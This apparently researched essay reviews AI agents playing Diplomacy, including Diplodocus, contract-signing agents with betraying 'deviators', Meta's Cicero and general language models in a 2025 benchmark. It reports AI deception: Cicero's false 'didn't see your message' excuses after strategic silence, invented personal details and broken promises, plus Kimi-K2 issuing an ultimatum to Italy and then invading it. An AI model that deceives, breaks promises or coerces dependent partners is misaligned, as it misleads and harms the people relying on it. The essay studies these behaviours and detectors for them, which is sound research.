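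In the standard game, players negotiate in private before each turn. Much of this negotiation is about support, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues on Cicero, an agent that plays by conversing with people. Everyone writes down their orders and reveals them simultaneously, and promises are not binding. A power that has promised support can attack instead, and its victim finds out too late to respond that turn.

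In *no-press Diplomacy*, also called Gunboat, players can't send messages, but they can still signal through their orders. For example, supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking achieves nothing on the board, but it suggests friendly intentions.

### Why practice against copies failed with people

Self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess and Go. In a balanced game with two opposed players, it can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. That guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation. There may be many workable ways to signal, share out territory or punish an attack, and agents that practise only with each other may settle on ways that people don't use. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare this to language, since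 agents that invented their own would be very unlikely to end up with English.

An earlier agent, DORA, had learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the seven-player game with anyone except copies of itself. Starting from a model of human play did not solve the problem, because the agent's play gradually became less human during self-play. Even two self-taught agents of equal skill could appear weak when playing together if they had learned incompatible ways of playing.

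Bakhtin and colleagues later entered DORA in a tournament with people and had three expert players assess its games without knowing which agent was which. One said that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Another criticized it for attacking Italy, its only ally, in a game it played as France, and thought that it failed to allow for vindictiveness. DORA seemed to play as though opponents would make the best move available. A person who has been attacked may prefer revenge, which DORA's games against copies of itself had given it little reason to expect.

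### How Diplodocus stayed close to human play

The researchers' own agent, Diplodocus, also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. They first trained a model to imitate moves from human games. During self-play, each simulated player then tried to maximize

expected score − λ × distance from the imitation model's play.

The distance measures how much the player's move probabilities differ from the imitation model's. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If λ is large, the player behaves like a typical human, and if it is close to zero, the player chooses moves only to maximize its score.

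For example, suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B's expected score is 2 percentage points higher. The best balance between the two aims comes from multiplying the probability that people choose each move by *e*^(expected score/λ), then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

| λ | Chance of A, the usual move | Chance of B, the better move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
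| 0.01 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

During a game, Diplodocus modeled the other players with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it predicted that they would make broadly human moves but avoid the worst human blunders. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001, which meant it pursued its score almost exclusively. The human data mainly shaped which moves it considered and what it predicted others would do.

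The tournament had 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. If a game ended in a draw, each player's score was the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score about 59%, 33% and 8%. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
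|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against models imitating people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. But Diplodocus also beat BRBot easily in a larger test among AI agents. BRBot's training resembled that of the 2017 Deal or No Deal agents, which learned to exploit a model that imitated people and then failed to reach deals with real ones. BRBot did much better with people than those agents did, although two of the three experts rated its cooperation as poor. The third complained that it signalled friendship to everyone at once, which made the signals uninformative. He or she also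 thought it looked "a little duplicitous" because it still attacked when it saw an opportunity.

The experts also disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another called very weak. One expert praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when its adjacent units could easily have taken their centres, while another thought the agent was mostly selfish. They were judging different games, so both may be right. No one counted how often the agents spared or attacked a weak ally, and because the agents exchanged no messages, there are no stated terms to compare.

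### What expert players learned about commitment

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gave Dharna and colleagues a more detailed account. When Diplodocus played Germany, it often built fleets early and attacked Scandinavia. Germany is traditionally a land power, and fleets do little to protect its border with France. The opening therefore depended on France not attacking, and most French players didn't. According to Zijlstra, they saw a Germany full of fleets as no threat.

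This is almost the reverse of making a partner dependent. Diplodocus left Germany vulnerable to France, which in ordinary bargaining would invite France to demand more. But where nobody can make a binding promise, being visibly unable to attack may be the best substitute for one. France could concentrate on its other borders, and Germany got the alliance it wanted without having to ask for it.

Zijlstra says experienced players learn to hold back, see who seems friendly and then commit. Diplodocus committed first, which was itself a strong argument for the alliance it favoured. Zijlstra now heads more readily for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, and he looks for alliances that let him do so from the start. He still won't play the full German opening, though he suspects it would raise his average score, because he hates the thought of throwing away a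 game he could have done well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as a general difference between reinforcement learning, which favours whatever scores best on average, and people, who often give extra weight to the worst case.

One of the experts who reviewed the tournament games complained that Diplodocus-High kept proposing its preferred alliance to players who had already turned it down. Another said that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn and sometimes abandoned one before benefiting from it.

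Diplodocus could also turn on a partner. In one game, it played Italy and moved into a home centre belonging to Zijlstra, who played Austria. Such a move normally means war. Diplodocus then built two fleets, which are of little use against Austria, and repeatedly supported Austrian units that didn't need support. Zijlstra took this to mean "I want to work with you". He started to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

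Diplodocus's friendly signals made Austria easier to attack, as a deliberate trap would have, but Diplodocus may not have planned the attack when it sent them. It simulated only one turn ahead and relied on a learned estimate of how good the resulting position was, so it may have supported Austria while that seemed best and attacked once Austria's weakness made attacking better. It had made no stated promise, so the attack did not break a commitment as defined here.

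### Agents that sign contracts

Kramár and colleagues gave silent Diplomacy agents a way to make explicit agreements. The agents had learned only which moves to make on the board. The researchers designed the contracts, the method for choosing among them and the responses to broken ones. With one partial exception, described below, their results show what these designed procedures achieve rather than what agents discover about negotiation on their own.

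They tried two kinds of contract, each covering a single turn. One, the *peace contract*, bars two players from moving into each other's territory or helping anyone else do so. The agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it improves the agent's own chance of winning. The terms are the same for everyone, so the agent can't ask a weaker partner for more.

The second kind of contract specifies what every unit on both sides will do, which leaves plenty to bargain over. An agent can sign only one such contract per turn. It chooses in five steps:

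1. It simulates the turn with no contracts at all to estimate each player's chance of winning. These are the first estimates of the no-deal values.
2. It draws up possible contracts with each other player, using moves that look good for one side without being too bad for the other.
3. It corrects the no-deal values. A player that fails to agree with one partner may sign with another, so the agent simulates the bargaining between all pairs and raises each player's no-deal value if a better alternative deal seems available. It repeats this several times, because each change affects the other pairs.
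4. It proposes to each player the contract with the highest Nash score, which is the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal values.
5. It compares the contracts it has proposed and received, and picks the partner whose best contract is most favourable to itself. A contract takes effect only if both sides choose it.

The third step makes the terms depend on who else would deal with the partner. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and a weak neighbour has 2%. They are considering two contracts, X and Y. The table covers two cases, one where the neighbour has no other ally and one where it has an alternative deal that would raise its chance to 3.5%.

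| Contract | Agent's chance | Neighbour's chance | Nash score, no other ally | Nash score, with another ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 13% | 6% | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 |
| Y | 17% | 4% | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 |

If the neighbour has no other possible ally, the agent proposes Y and has a 17% chance of winning, compared with 13% when the neighbour does have one and the agent proposes X. The agent exploits its neighbour's dependence because the researchers used the Nash solution, which they chose to find balanced contracts that both sides would accept. The procedure also limits how greedy an agent can be, since a partner with several offers will probably ignore a one-sided one.

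Agents using full contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as the agents without contracts they played against, and peace contracts gave an advantage of up to 56%. The advantage grew with the number of agents able to sign contracts, as expected if it came from coordination. The agents without contracts were in a similar position to the third player in Gifting. The win rates do not show how much of the advantage came from demanding more from weak partners, and coordinated moves may account for nearly all of it. One could test this by running the same games with the third step switched off, so that the agents ignored their partners' alternative deals.

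### Broken contracts and punishment

Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their contracts, which had been binding until then. They introduced *deviators*, which sign contracts like the other agents but break them when that benefits them. The simplest kind chooses its moves as if it had never signed any contracts. A more sophisticated kind, the *conditional deviator*, assumes that its partner will keep the contract, looks for the best reply and breaks its own promise if that raises its chance of winning.

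Deviators won up to almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. A conditional deviator with a full contract knows exactly what its partner's units are about to do, which is very valuable when all players move at once. The loyal agents also kept signing new contracts with players that had just betrayed them, which few people would do.

The researchers tried two defences. One type of agent refuses all further contracts with a player that has broken one. This refusal removed much of the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other type, the *sanctioning agent*, responds to a broken contract by choosing moves for the rest of the game that maximize its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. It will therefore give up one percentage point of its own chance to reduce the deviator's by more than one. When most players were sanctioning agents, conditional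 deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

Refusing contracts with a deviator leaves it fewer possible partners, which lowers its no-deal value in later negotiations. Sanctions also hurt a deviator that never seeks another contract. Each victim reacts only to contracts broken with itself, so a deviator can keep dealing with players it hasn't yet betrayed. A shared record of broken contracts might have strengthened both defences.

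Kramár and colleagues next looked for a deviator that could do well against six sanctioning agents. Their *learned deviator* keeps every contract until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and the partners it has signed with pose little threat of retaliation. A partner poses little threat if it is too weak to do much damage, or so dominant that it would probably attack anyway. The researchers chose these two conditions, so the timing of the betrayal was learned only in the sense that a computer search found the two thresholds that won most often.

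| | Peace contracts | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The best deviator was thus honest nearly all the time and kept an advantage of only 1.7%. If every game had a single winner, that would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The deviator won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but this overstates the value of betrayal because it waited for favourable positions. Human players, too, often keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the rules of Diplomacy reward this approach for humans and AI agents alike.

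The learned deviator agrees to ordinary terms and often breaks them when its partners are weak, because they can do little about it. This differs from exploiting their dependence, which would mean demanding better terms from them. A player with few alternatives can suffer either way. Having another possible ally would help it negotiate better terms, but only the threat of retaliation would deter the betrayal.

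That threat may not last, because punishing a deviator lowers the punisher's own chances of winning. If the sanctioning agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing and others might start breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is nearly, but not completely, stable. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help keep agents honest.

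## Cicero: Diplomacy in conversation with people

Cicero, which Meta's AI researchers presented in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy against people who didn't know it was a machine. Unlike the contract-signing agents, it had to persuade other players to help it, in private chats before each turn. It scored far higher than the human players. People still disagree about whether it was honest with its allies and how much its messages contributed to its success.

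### From planned moves to messages

Cicero has two main parts. A planner predicts what every player will do this turn and chooses Cicero's orders, and a dialogue model writes messages that fit the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues built the dialogue model by taking a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and training it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy.

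A model that only imitated human players' messages would sometimes lie, as they do. The researchers therefore gave the model an *intent* along with each message: a set of orders for the sender and the recipient. A second model labelled each message with the orders it implied, whether or not the sender had carried them out. If the researchers had used the orders that players submitted, a game in which England promised to support France and then attacked would have taught the model to pair a plan to attack with a promise of support.

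Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how they kept the worst lying out of the second model's training data. For each turn, they estimated how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then removed the 5% of turns where a complaint was most likely.

During a game, the intents come from the planner. It starts with a prediction of what people would do, given the board and the conversation, and shifts this towards moves that would benefit each player, much as Diplodocus did. An ally's promise therefore makes the promised move more likely in Cicero's forecast, but less so if the ally would gain by breaking it. Cicero then chooses the orders with the highest value of

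expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability of those orders, given the conversation).

The second term only slightly favours orders that fit Cicero's messages. Even when the conversation makes one set of orders a hundred times as likely as another, Cicero will choose the less likely set if it raises the expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points, about a tenth of an average player's score. The expected score comes from training without conversation, so it probably leaves out much of the harm a broken promise does to trust.

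Cicero also decides what to ask of the recipient. To avoid requesting orders that the recipient probably wouldn't give, it considers only those at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the planner's forecast and in a model of what people tend to discuss at that point. It then picks the one that is best for itself. For example, suppose Cicero is playing Austria, and both models give a 50% chance that Italy will stay put, 20% that it will support Austria and 2% that it will abandon Venice. Cicero might gain most from an empty Venice, but 2% is below the cut-off of 5%, so it asks for support.

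This resembles a take-it-or-leave-it offer more than the Nash bargaining solution that the contract-signing agents used. In the pie of 10 with both no-deal values at 2, a player making a single final offer can ask for almost 8 instead of 5. A recipient with poor alternatives also has reason to grant more requests, and the planner treats moves that benefit a player as more likely. Cicero may therefore have asked more of allies with few alternatives. If so, its designers built in this behavior, perhaps unintentionally.

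Cicero's requests had to resemble human ones and its allies could haggle, which would have limited how much it could exploit players with few alternatives. Nobody has tested whether it did exploit them, though the game records might show it. One could estimate what each side would have gained from the deals Cicero proposed, and see whether it offered a smaller share to players with only one possible ally.

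### One message, and the drafts that Cicero held back

In an illustrative example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays Austria and plans to move its army from Vienna to Bohemia. It also selects an order for Italy to support that move from Tyrolia. The dialogue model receives both orders, along with the board and the conversation so far, and drafts a friendly message suggesting that Italian support into Bohemia would help both countries grow. The draft passes the filters, and Cicero sends it.

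Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it now replies that it has ordered Serbia to support Greece into Bulgaria. At the end of the turn, it submits the last orders it planned.

Cicero filtered its draft messages before sending them. A set of 16 classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53% of drafts in its tournament games as probable nonsense. A second filter removed about 19% of drafts in live games because they made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely.

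Another filter dealt with honest messages that would hurt Cicero. If Cicero tells a neighbour which province it is about to attack, the neighbour can defend it. Cicero drafted eight messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each and estimated its own resulting score. If the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a tenth, it discarded the three lowest-scoring messages and sent one of the rest at random. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When expert players compared discarded messages with accepted ones and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

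These filters select messages partly for their effect on the listener, so even if every message was true, Cicero chose what to tell people partly by predicting what they would do next. Brown and colleagues say that one aim was to influence the partner's moves to Cicero's benefit. They also warn that similar methods could help someone defraud people, although any manipulation here was limited to plans in a board game.

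### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. It sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

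The researchers told the players about Cicero only after the study. They expected people to treat a known machine differently, partly because some players in an earlier experiment without messages had tried to identify the agent to attack it. During the games, no player sent a message suggesting they had noticed Cicero, though one voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped Cicero go unnoticed, because rushed people also make odd mistakes.

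The league tested Cicero as a whole. To measure how much its messages contributed, the researchers would also have needed to enter a version that sent fewer messages or none.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Its honesty was partly tactical. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, lying helps casual players, who can't plan well, but strong players benefit more from alliances that allow complicated joint plans. In a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its planned move but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, and that the team could see it meant its messages when it sent them.

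*AI Deception* disputes this, using records of Cicero's games. In its main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The survey calls this premeditated deception because Cicero approached England only after plotting with Germany. The survey also lists betrayals, including one in which Cicero agreed to a demilitarized zone with England, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England.

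This disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. A player can state a plan it doesn't have, state a real plan and later change it, or keep quiet about a plan. Goff was denying that Cicero did the first. The survey's definition covers systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the deception is intended.

Cicero's design made it hard, though not impossible, for it to misstate its orders for the current turn. When the researchers checked 1,013 messages from five games with an early version, they found 20 that contradicted its plan at the time. The filter they tuned on those messages caught 65% of such cases, so a few would still get through. Meta used a "truthful" subset of the data only to train the model that labelled messages, though *AI Deception* presents training on that subset as one of Meta's safeguards. The dialogue model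 learned from liars' messages too, with labels that matched what the liars said.

The safeguard also covered very little of what players talk about. For later turns, Cicero's intents came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year did not reflect a plan Cicero had made. An intent is a list of orders, so it can't express a loyalty, a condition or an excuse. When a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to stop the model from inventing a personal life, but they couldn't anticipate everything it might make up.

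The promise to England was conditional, so it also went beyond what an intent could express. To know whether Cicero was lying, we would need to see the orders it was planning when it made the promise. If they included an attack on England, the reassurance was false when Cicero sent it. If not, the dialogue model may have produced what people typically say to a nervous neighbour. The sequence of messages looks bad, but it doesn't settle the question. Cicero considered the effect of its messages only on the current turn, so it can't have plotted a false friendship over several years of the game, but it could have prepared an attack for the same turn.

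Changes of plan are easier to judge because they are broken commitments in the sense used here, whether or not Cicero meant the promise when it made it. The designers built a system that reconsiders its orders after every message and gives only slight weight to what it has said. Such a system will predictably break some promises, so it is too generous to call them accidents. In one game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first.

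### Silence and a convenient excuse

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player quoted earlier on Diplodocus, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often stopped writing to a player when it planned to attack them or do something else they would resent. Its draft messages were honest about the plan, and the filters rejected them because sending them would be a strategic mistake. It also sometimes went quiet when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

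The published value filter discards only three of eight drafts, so it could not by itself have caused complete silence. The other filters may have contributed. As Bakhtin and colleagues note, people rarely announce hostile plans honestly, so messages that honestly announced them would have been unlike most of the training data.

The next turn, Cicero would often apologize. It said it had not seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. This was untrue. Zijlstra thinks Cicero had picked up the excuse from human players, who often say something similar after a silence. It worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. The ally would forgive the apparent mistake and keep cooperating, while Cicero kept the better position it had gained.

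Of the published accounts, Zijlstra's comes closest to showing Cicero profiting from an ally's trust through conversation. It also shows how little a rule against misstating one's orders can achieve, because Cicero could follow the rule by saying nothing and then give a false reason for its silence, which the rule did not cover. Zijlstra gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happened or how much it raised Cicero's score.

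### Games against people who knew about the machine

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games and measured how players used their messages. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The researchers recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. These players knew that machines were playing. Before negotiating each turn, they recorded the orders they planned. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies.

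Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero's advantage over people varied by country. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, against 7.9 for Cicero, while people playing Italy averaged 3.9, against 4.1 for Cicero.

To detect broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compared these with the orders players submitted. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that wasn't in the recipient's original plan.

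| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often per message as they did to each other. But it sent about 205 messages a game, compared with 107 for each person, so the totals per game were nearly the same. The program detected about 1.3 broken commitments for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

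Even these counts are rough. The detector's precision was only 0.51, so about half of the messages it flagged were not broken commitments. It also missed 29% of the broken commitments that an expert found. It could only detect promises about particular moves, so it might not count a player who pledged a lasting alliance and then attacked. If the detector misclassified people's messages more often than Cicero's, that alone could explain much of the difference in the table.

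People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five by other people. They also reported lying to Cicero more often, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

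The persuasion results are more reliable, with a precision of 0.81, but they may understate Cicero's ability to persuade people who don't know it's an AI. By the end of a game, the players could usually tell which opponents were machines, and some may have ignored good advice for that reason. Cicero also tends to ask for moves it already predicts the recipient will make, and the researchers didn't count a move as persuasion if the recipient was already planning it.

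### Better moves or better talk?

In a separate test, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. Three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in a third of the games, sent only information about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Limiting messages to moves worked best, adding about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

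The effect of messages was too small to distinguish from zero, but the test could not rule out a moderate one. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.5 centres to a gain of 0.9, compared with an average of just under five per player. More importantly, the games had no human players to reassure or mislead. Copies of Cicero already predict each other's moves well without talking, so messages may matter more among people.

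In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, more bluntly calls what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. His claim is hard to accept because his own study found a low rate of broken commitments. In an earlier test, two expert players also judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, though both players belonged to Meta's team.

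Some of Cicero's conversations did change what other players did. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played France and tried to get Tunis from Turkey, which refused to give it up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome. When Turkey called those targets impossible, Cicero listed moves towards Rome, and Turkey changed its mind. Cicero persuaded Turkey by showing it a better use for its units, which made Tunis less of a loss and is almost the opposite of exploiting dependence. The researchers picked the conversation as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often Cicero bargained like this.

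In another example, Cicero, again as France, offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted that England would retreat and withdrew its own forces. If England replied with hostility, Cicero prepared for an attack. If England agreed only if Cicero moved its armies out of two coastal provinces, Cicero withdrew its fleet but left the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable. Cicero adjusted its plans in response to conversation, but unlike the 2017 imitation model, it didn't accept a bad deal just because someone proposed one.

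Better moves probably explain most of Cicero's success. Diplodocus scored about as well against people without sending any messages, although it faced different opponents in a different form of the game. There is little evidence that Cicero's advantage came from manipulating its allies. But Cicero may have needed its messages to avoid falling behind, because a player who stays silent while everyone else is talking will find it hard to get support and may become an easy target.

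A better test would hide Cicero's identity, as the league did, and limit what it can say in a randomly chosen half of its games. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a small version, with five to ten games in which Cicero could tell people only about moves, but the players would know that machines were taking part.

### Using Cicero to detect deceptive proposals

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since used part of Cicero to protect people from deception. *Should I Trust You?* describes how they look for offers that are too good to be true, using Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player to calculate three quantities for each proposal.

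Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises something in return. If Austria keeps its promise, Italy expects to score 18% by helping and 15% by sticking to its own plan. This difference of 3 percentage points is the *bait*. If Italy helps and Austria attacks, Italy expects only 10%, and this 8-point drop is the *switch*. Austria expects 20% from attacking if Italy has helped and 14% if it has not, and this 6-point difference is Austria's *edge*. A small neural network uses these three numbers and the text of the message to determine whether to flag it.

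The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, in which senders had marked 80 messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19 of them, a precision of 0.95. The researchers had hoped to catch as many lies as possible, but the detector missed the other 61, two thirds of which contained no explicit proposal about moves. The 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 caught more than half of the lies when asked directly, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages, far too many to be useful.

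Precision fell to 0.727 on Meta's larger collection of games, which includes both people's and Cicero's messages. Reviewers of those games compared promises with the orders that followed, so they could confirm that a player had broken a promise but not whether the player had intended to break it.

The detector's one false alarm in the first test came when Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three numbers measure temptation and exposure, which are good reasons for caution but do not show what the other player intends. They are also a poor guide to exploitation of dependence, because a player who openly demands harsh terms from a weak neighbour and then keeps to them offers very little bait and commits no betrayal.

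## General language models playing Diplomacy

Meta built Cicero for Diplomacy alone. Since 2025, researchers have also had general language models play it without special training, using only a written description of the board and some instructions. Nobody gave these models a bargaining procedure, so if they press a weak neighbour for better terms, they have found that tactic themselves. However, their instructions strongly encourage them to expand, and in most of the published games they play against one small model that gives way easily.

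### How a general model plays

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) describe a program that lets almost any language model play. Each turn, the program converts the board into text. The entry for Venice, for example, lists who holds it, what borders it, where the nearest foreign units are and which supply centres are closest. The model also receives its legal orders, the results of past turns, its private diary and its own rating of every other player, on a scale from enemy to ally.

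The players then exchange several rounds of private or public messages. Afterwards each model summarises the talks for its own use, because it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders. Its instructions are to list the moves it has agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them", which implies that keeping a promise is optional.

In the standard instructions, the researchers also set the goal of "world domination" and tell the model to expand aggressively, but they don't mention weak neighbours or how to bargain with them. The models therefore chose whom to threaten and what to demand. In the 2026 conference version, Duffy and colleagues add that the program "intentionally elicits" behaviour such as betrayal.

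### Scores against six copies of a small model

Duffy and colleagues compared models by having each one play France in 20 games, which ended in 1925 at the latest and allowed three rounds of messages before each set of moves. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, played the other six countries. A surviving player scored 25, one point for each year since 1900, plus its number of supply centres. A winner also got a point for each year remaining until 1925. France would score 35 if it held 10 centres in 1925, and 53 if it won with 18 centres in 1915.

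OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI 40.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5. The lowest of the 12 published averages was 29.4, for Google's small Gemma 3 12B. The leaders' margins of error were about 3 points, so their order is uncertain. Models that people preferred in general chat also tended to score higher.

Other players stayed friendlier to o3 than to Kimi-K2 as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held o3 back by making it less likely to take territory from allies. When they removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. This fits their explanation, but Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking, perhaps because its threats worked. The 0.65-point lead was also too uncertain to show that messages made any difference.

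### Promises and what followed

The researchers tracked the promises that four models made in eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether the player had kept them, based on the orders that followed. The table shows the share of each type of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Staying out of conflicts | Joint attacks | Support for a unit |
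|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Kimi-K2 promised more joint attacks, which all four models often failed to carry out, but this explains little of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's rate of under 1% because that was a share of all its messages, not just its promises.

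Duffy and colleagues think the models made promises that were easy to keep and broke those that limited their freedom. But many of the broken promises may be mistakes. In the benchmark, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. The prompt also lists how a player can support its own units, but the player must work out how to support anyone else's, so a confused player would often fail to give the support it had promised. GPT-4o could also count a suggestion such as "let's" as a promise.

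Promises to stay out of a conflict are better evidence, since a player can keep them by leaving others alone. Kimi-K2 broke such promises almost three times as often as Gemini did. The models also betrayed neighbours more often than distant players, but neighbours are easier to attack. These figures do not show whether the victims were weak or had other allies.

### Kimi-K2's ultimatum to Italy

In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906, France told Italy to pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice. If Italy agreed, France would move an army into Tuscany, next to Rome, and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. If Italy refused, France threatened "war with a French boot on your throat". The move into Tuscany conceded little to Italy, and Duffy and colleagues count it among France's demands.

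Italy complied fully, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. France wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings.

The ultimatum exploited Italy's dependence and also created some of it, since France itself threatened the war that made refusing so dangerous. Once the French army was in Tuscany, Italy was even less able to refuse the next demand. France didn't need to feign interest in anything or lie about its alternatives. The invasion was a separate wrong because it broke France's commitment to "peace with a secure Italian boot" if Italy complied.

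The case shows that a general model can get its way with an ultimatum without anyone telling it to threaten Italy. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked the game as an illustration. Nor does it show that Italy's weakness prompted the ultimatum, since Kimi-K2 might have sent the same message to a strong Italy. The outcome also depended on Devstral-Small, which played Italy and obeyed. A person in that position might have asked Austria for help or refused to let a French army into Tuscany.

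Duffy and colleagues contrast this with a game in which Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey could have defended itself but gave way, and Russia then moved on Ankara as well. By autumn 1905, Turkey had only a fleet in Syria left. Russia asked it to disband the fleet in return for "an honourable exit" and a promise not to pester it in future games. Turkey agreed and even passed on intelligence about Italy.

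The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones. Two games can't establish this, because Kimi-K2 also had a different country and a much worse position in the second. The published prompts identify opponents only by country, so Kimi-K2 would have had to infer their strength from their messages and moves. The main benchmark doesn't allow a comparison because every opponent was Devstral-Small.

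As models gained units in the study, their messages generally became more aggressive, though the size of the effect varied by model. They also increasingly rated other players as enemies, with Claude Opus 4 as an exception. These changes are consistent with models pressing weaker neighbours harder, but a model can write aggressively without demanding better terms. Another possible explanation is that a large power has more reason to fear that the others will unite against it.

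Duffy and colleagues could test this directly with their tool that replays a single turn dozens of times while changing one thing. For example, they could replay autumn 1906 with and without an Austrian offer to defend Italy and compare what France demands.

### A player with no friends

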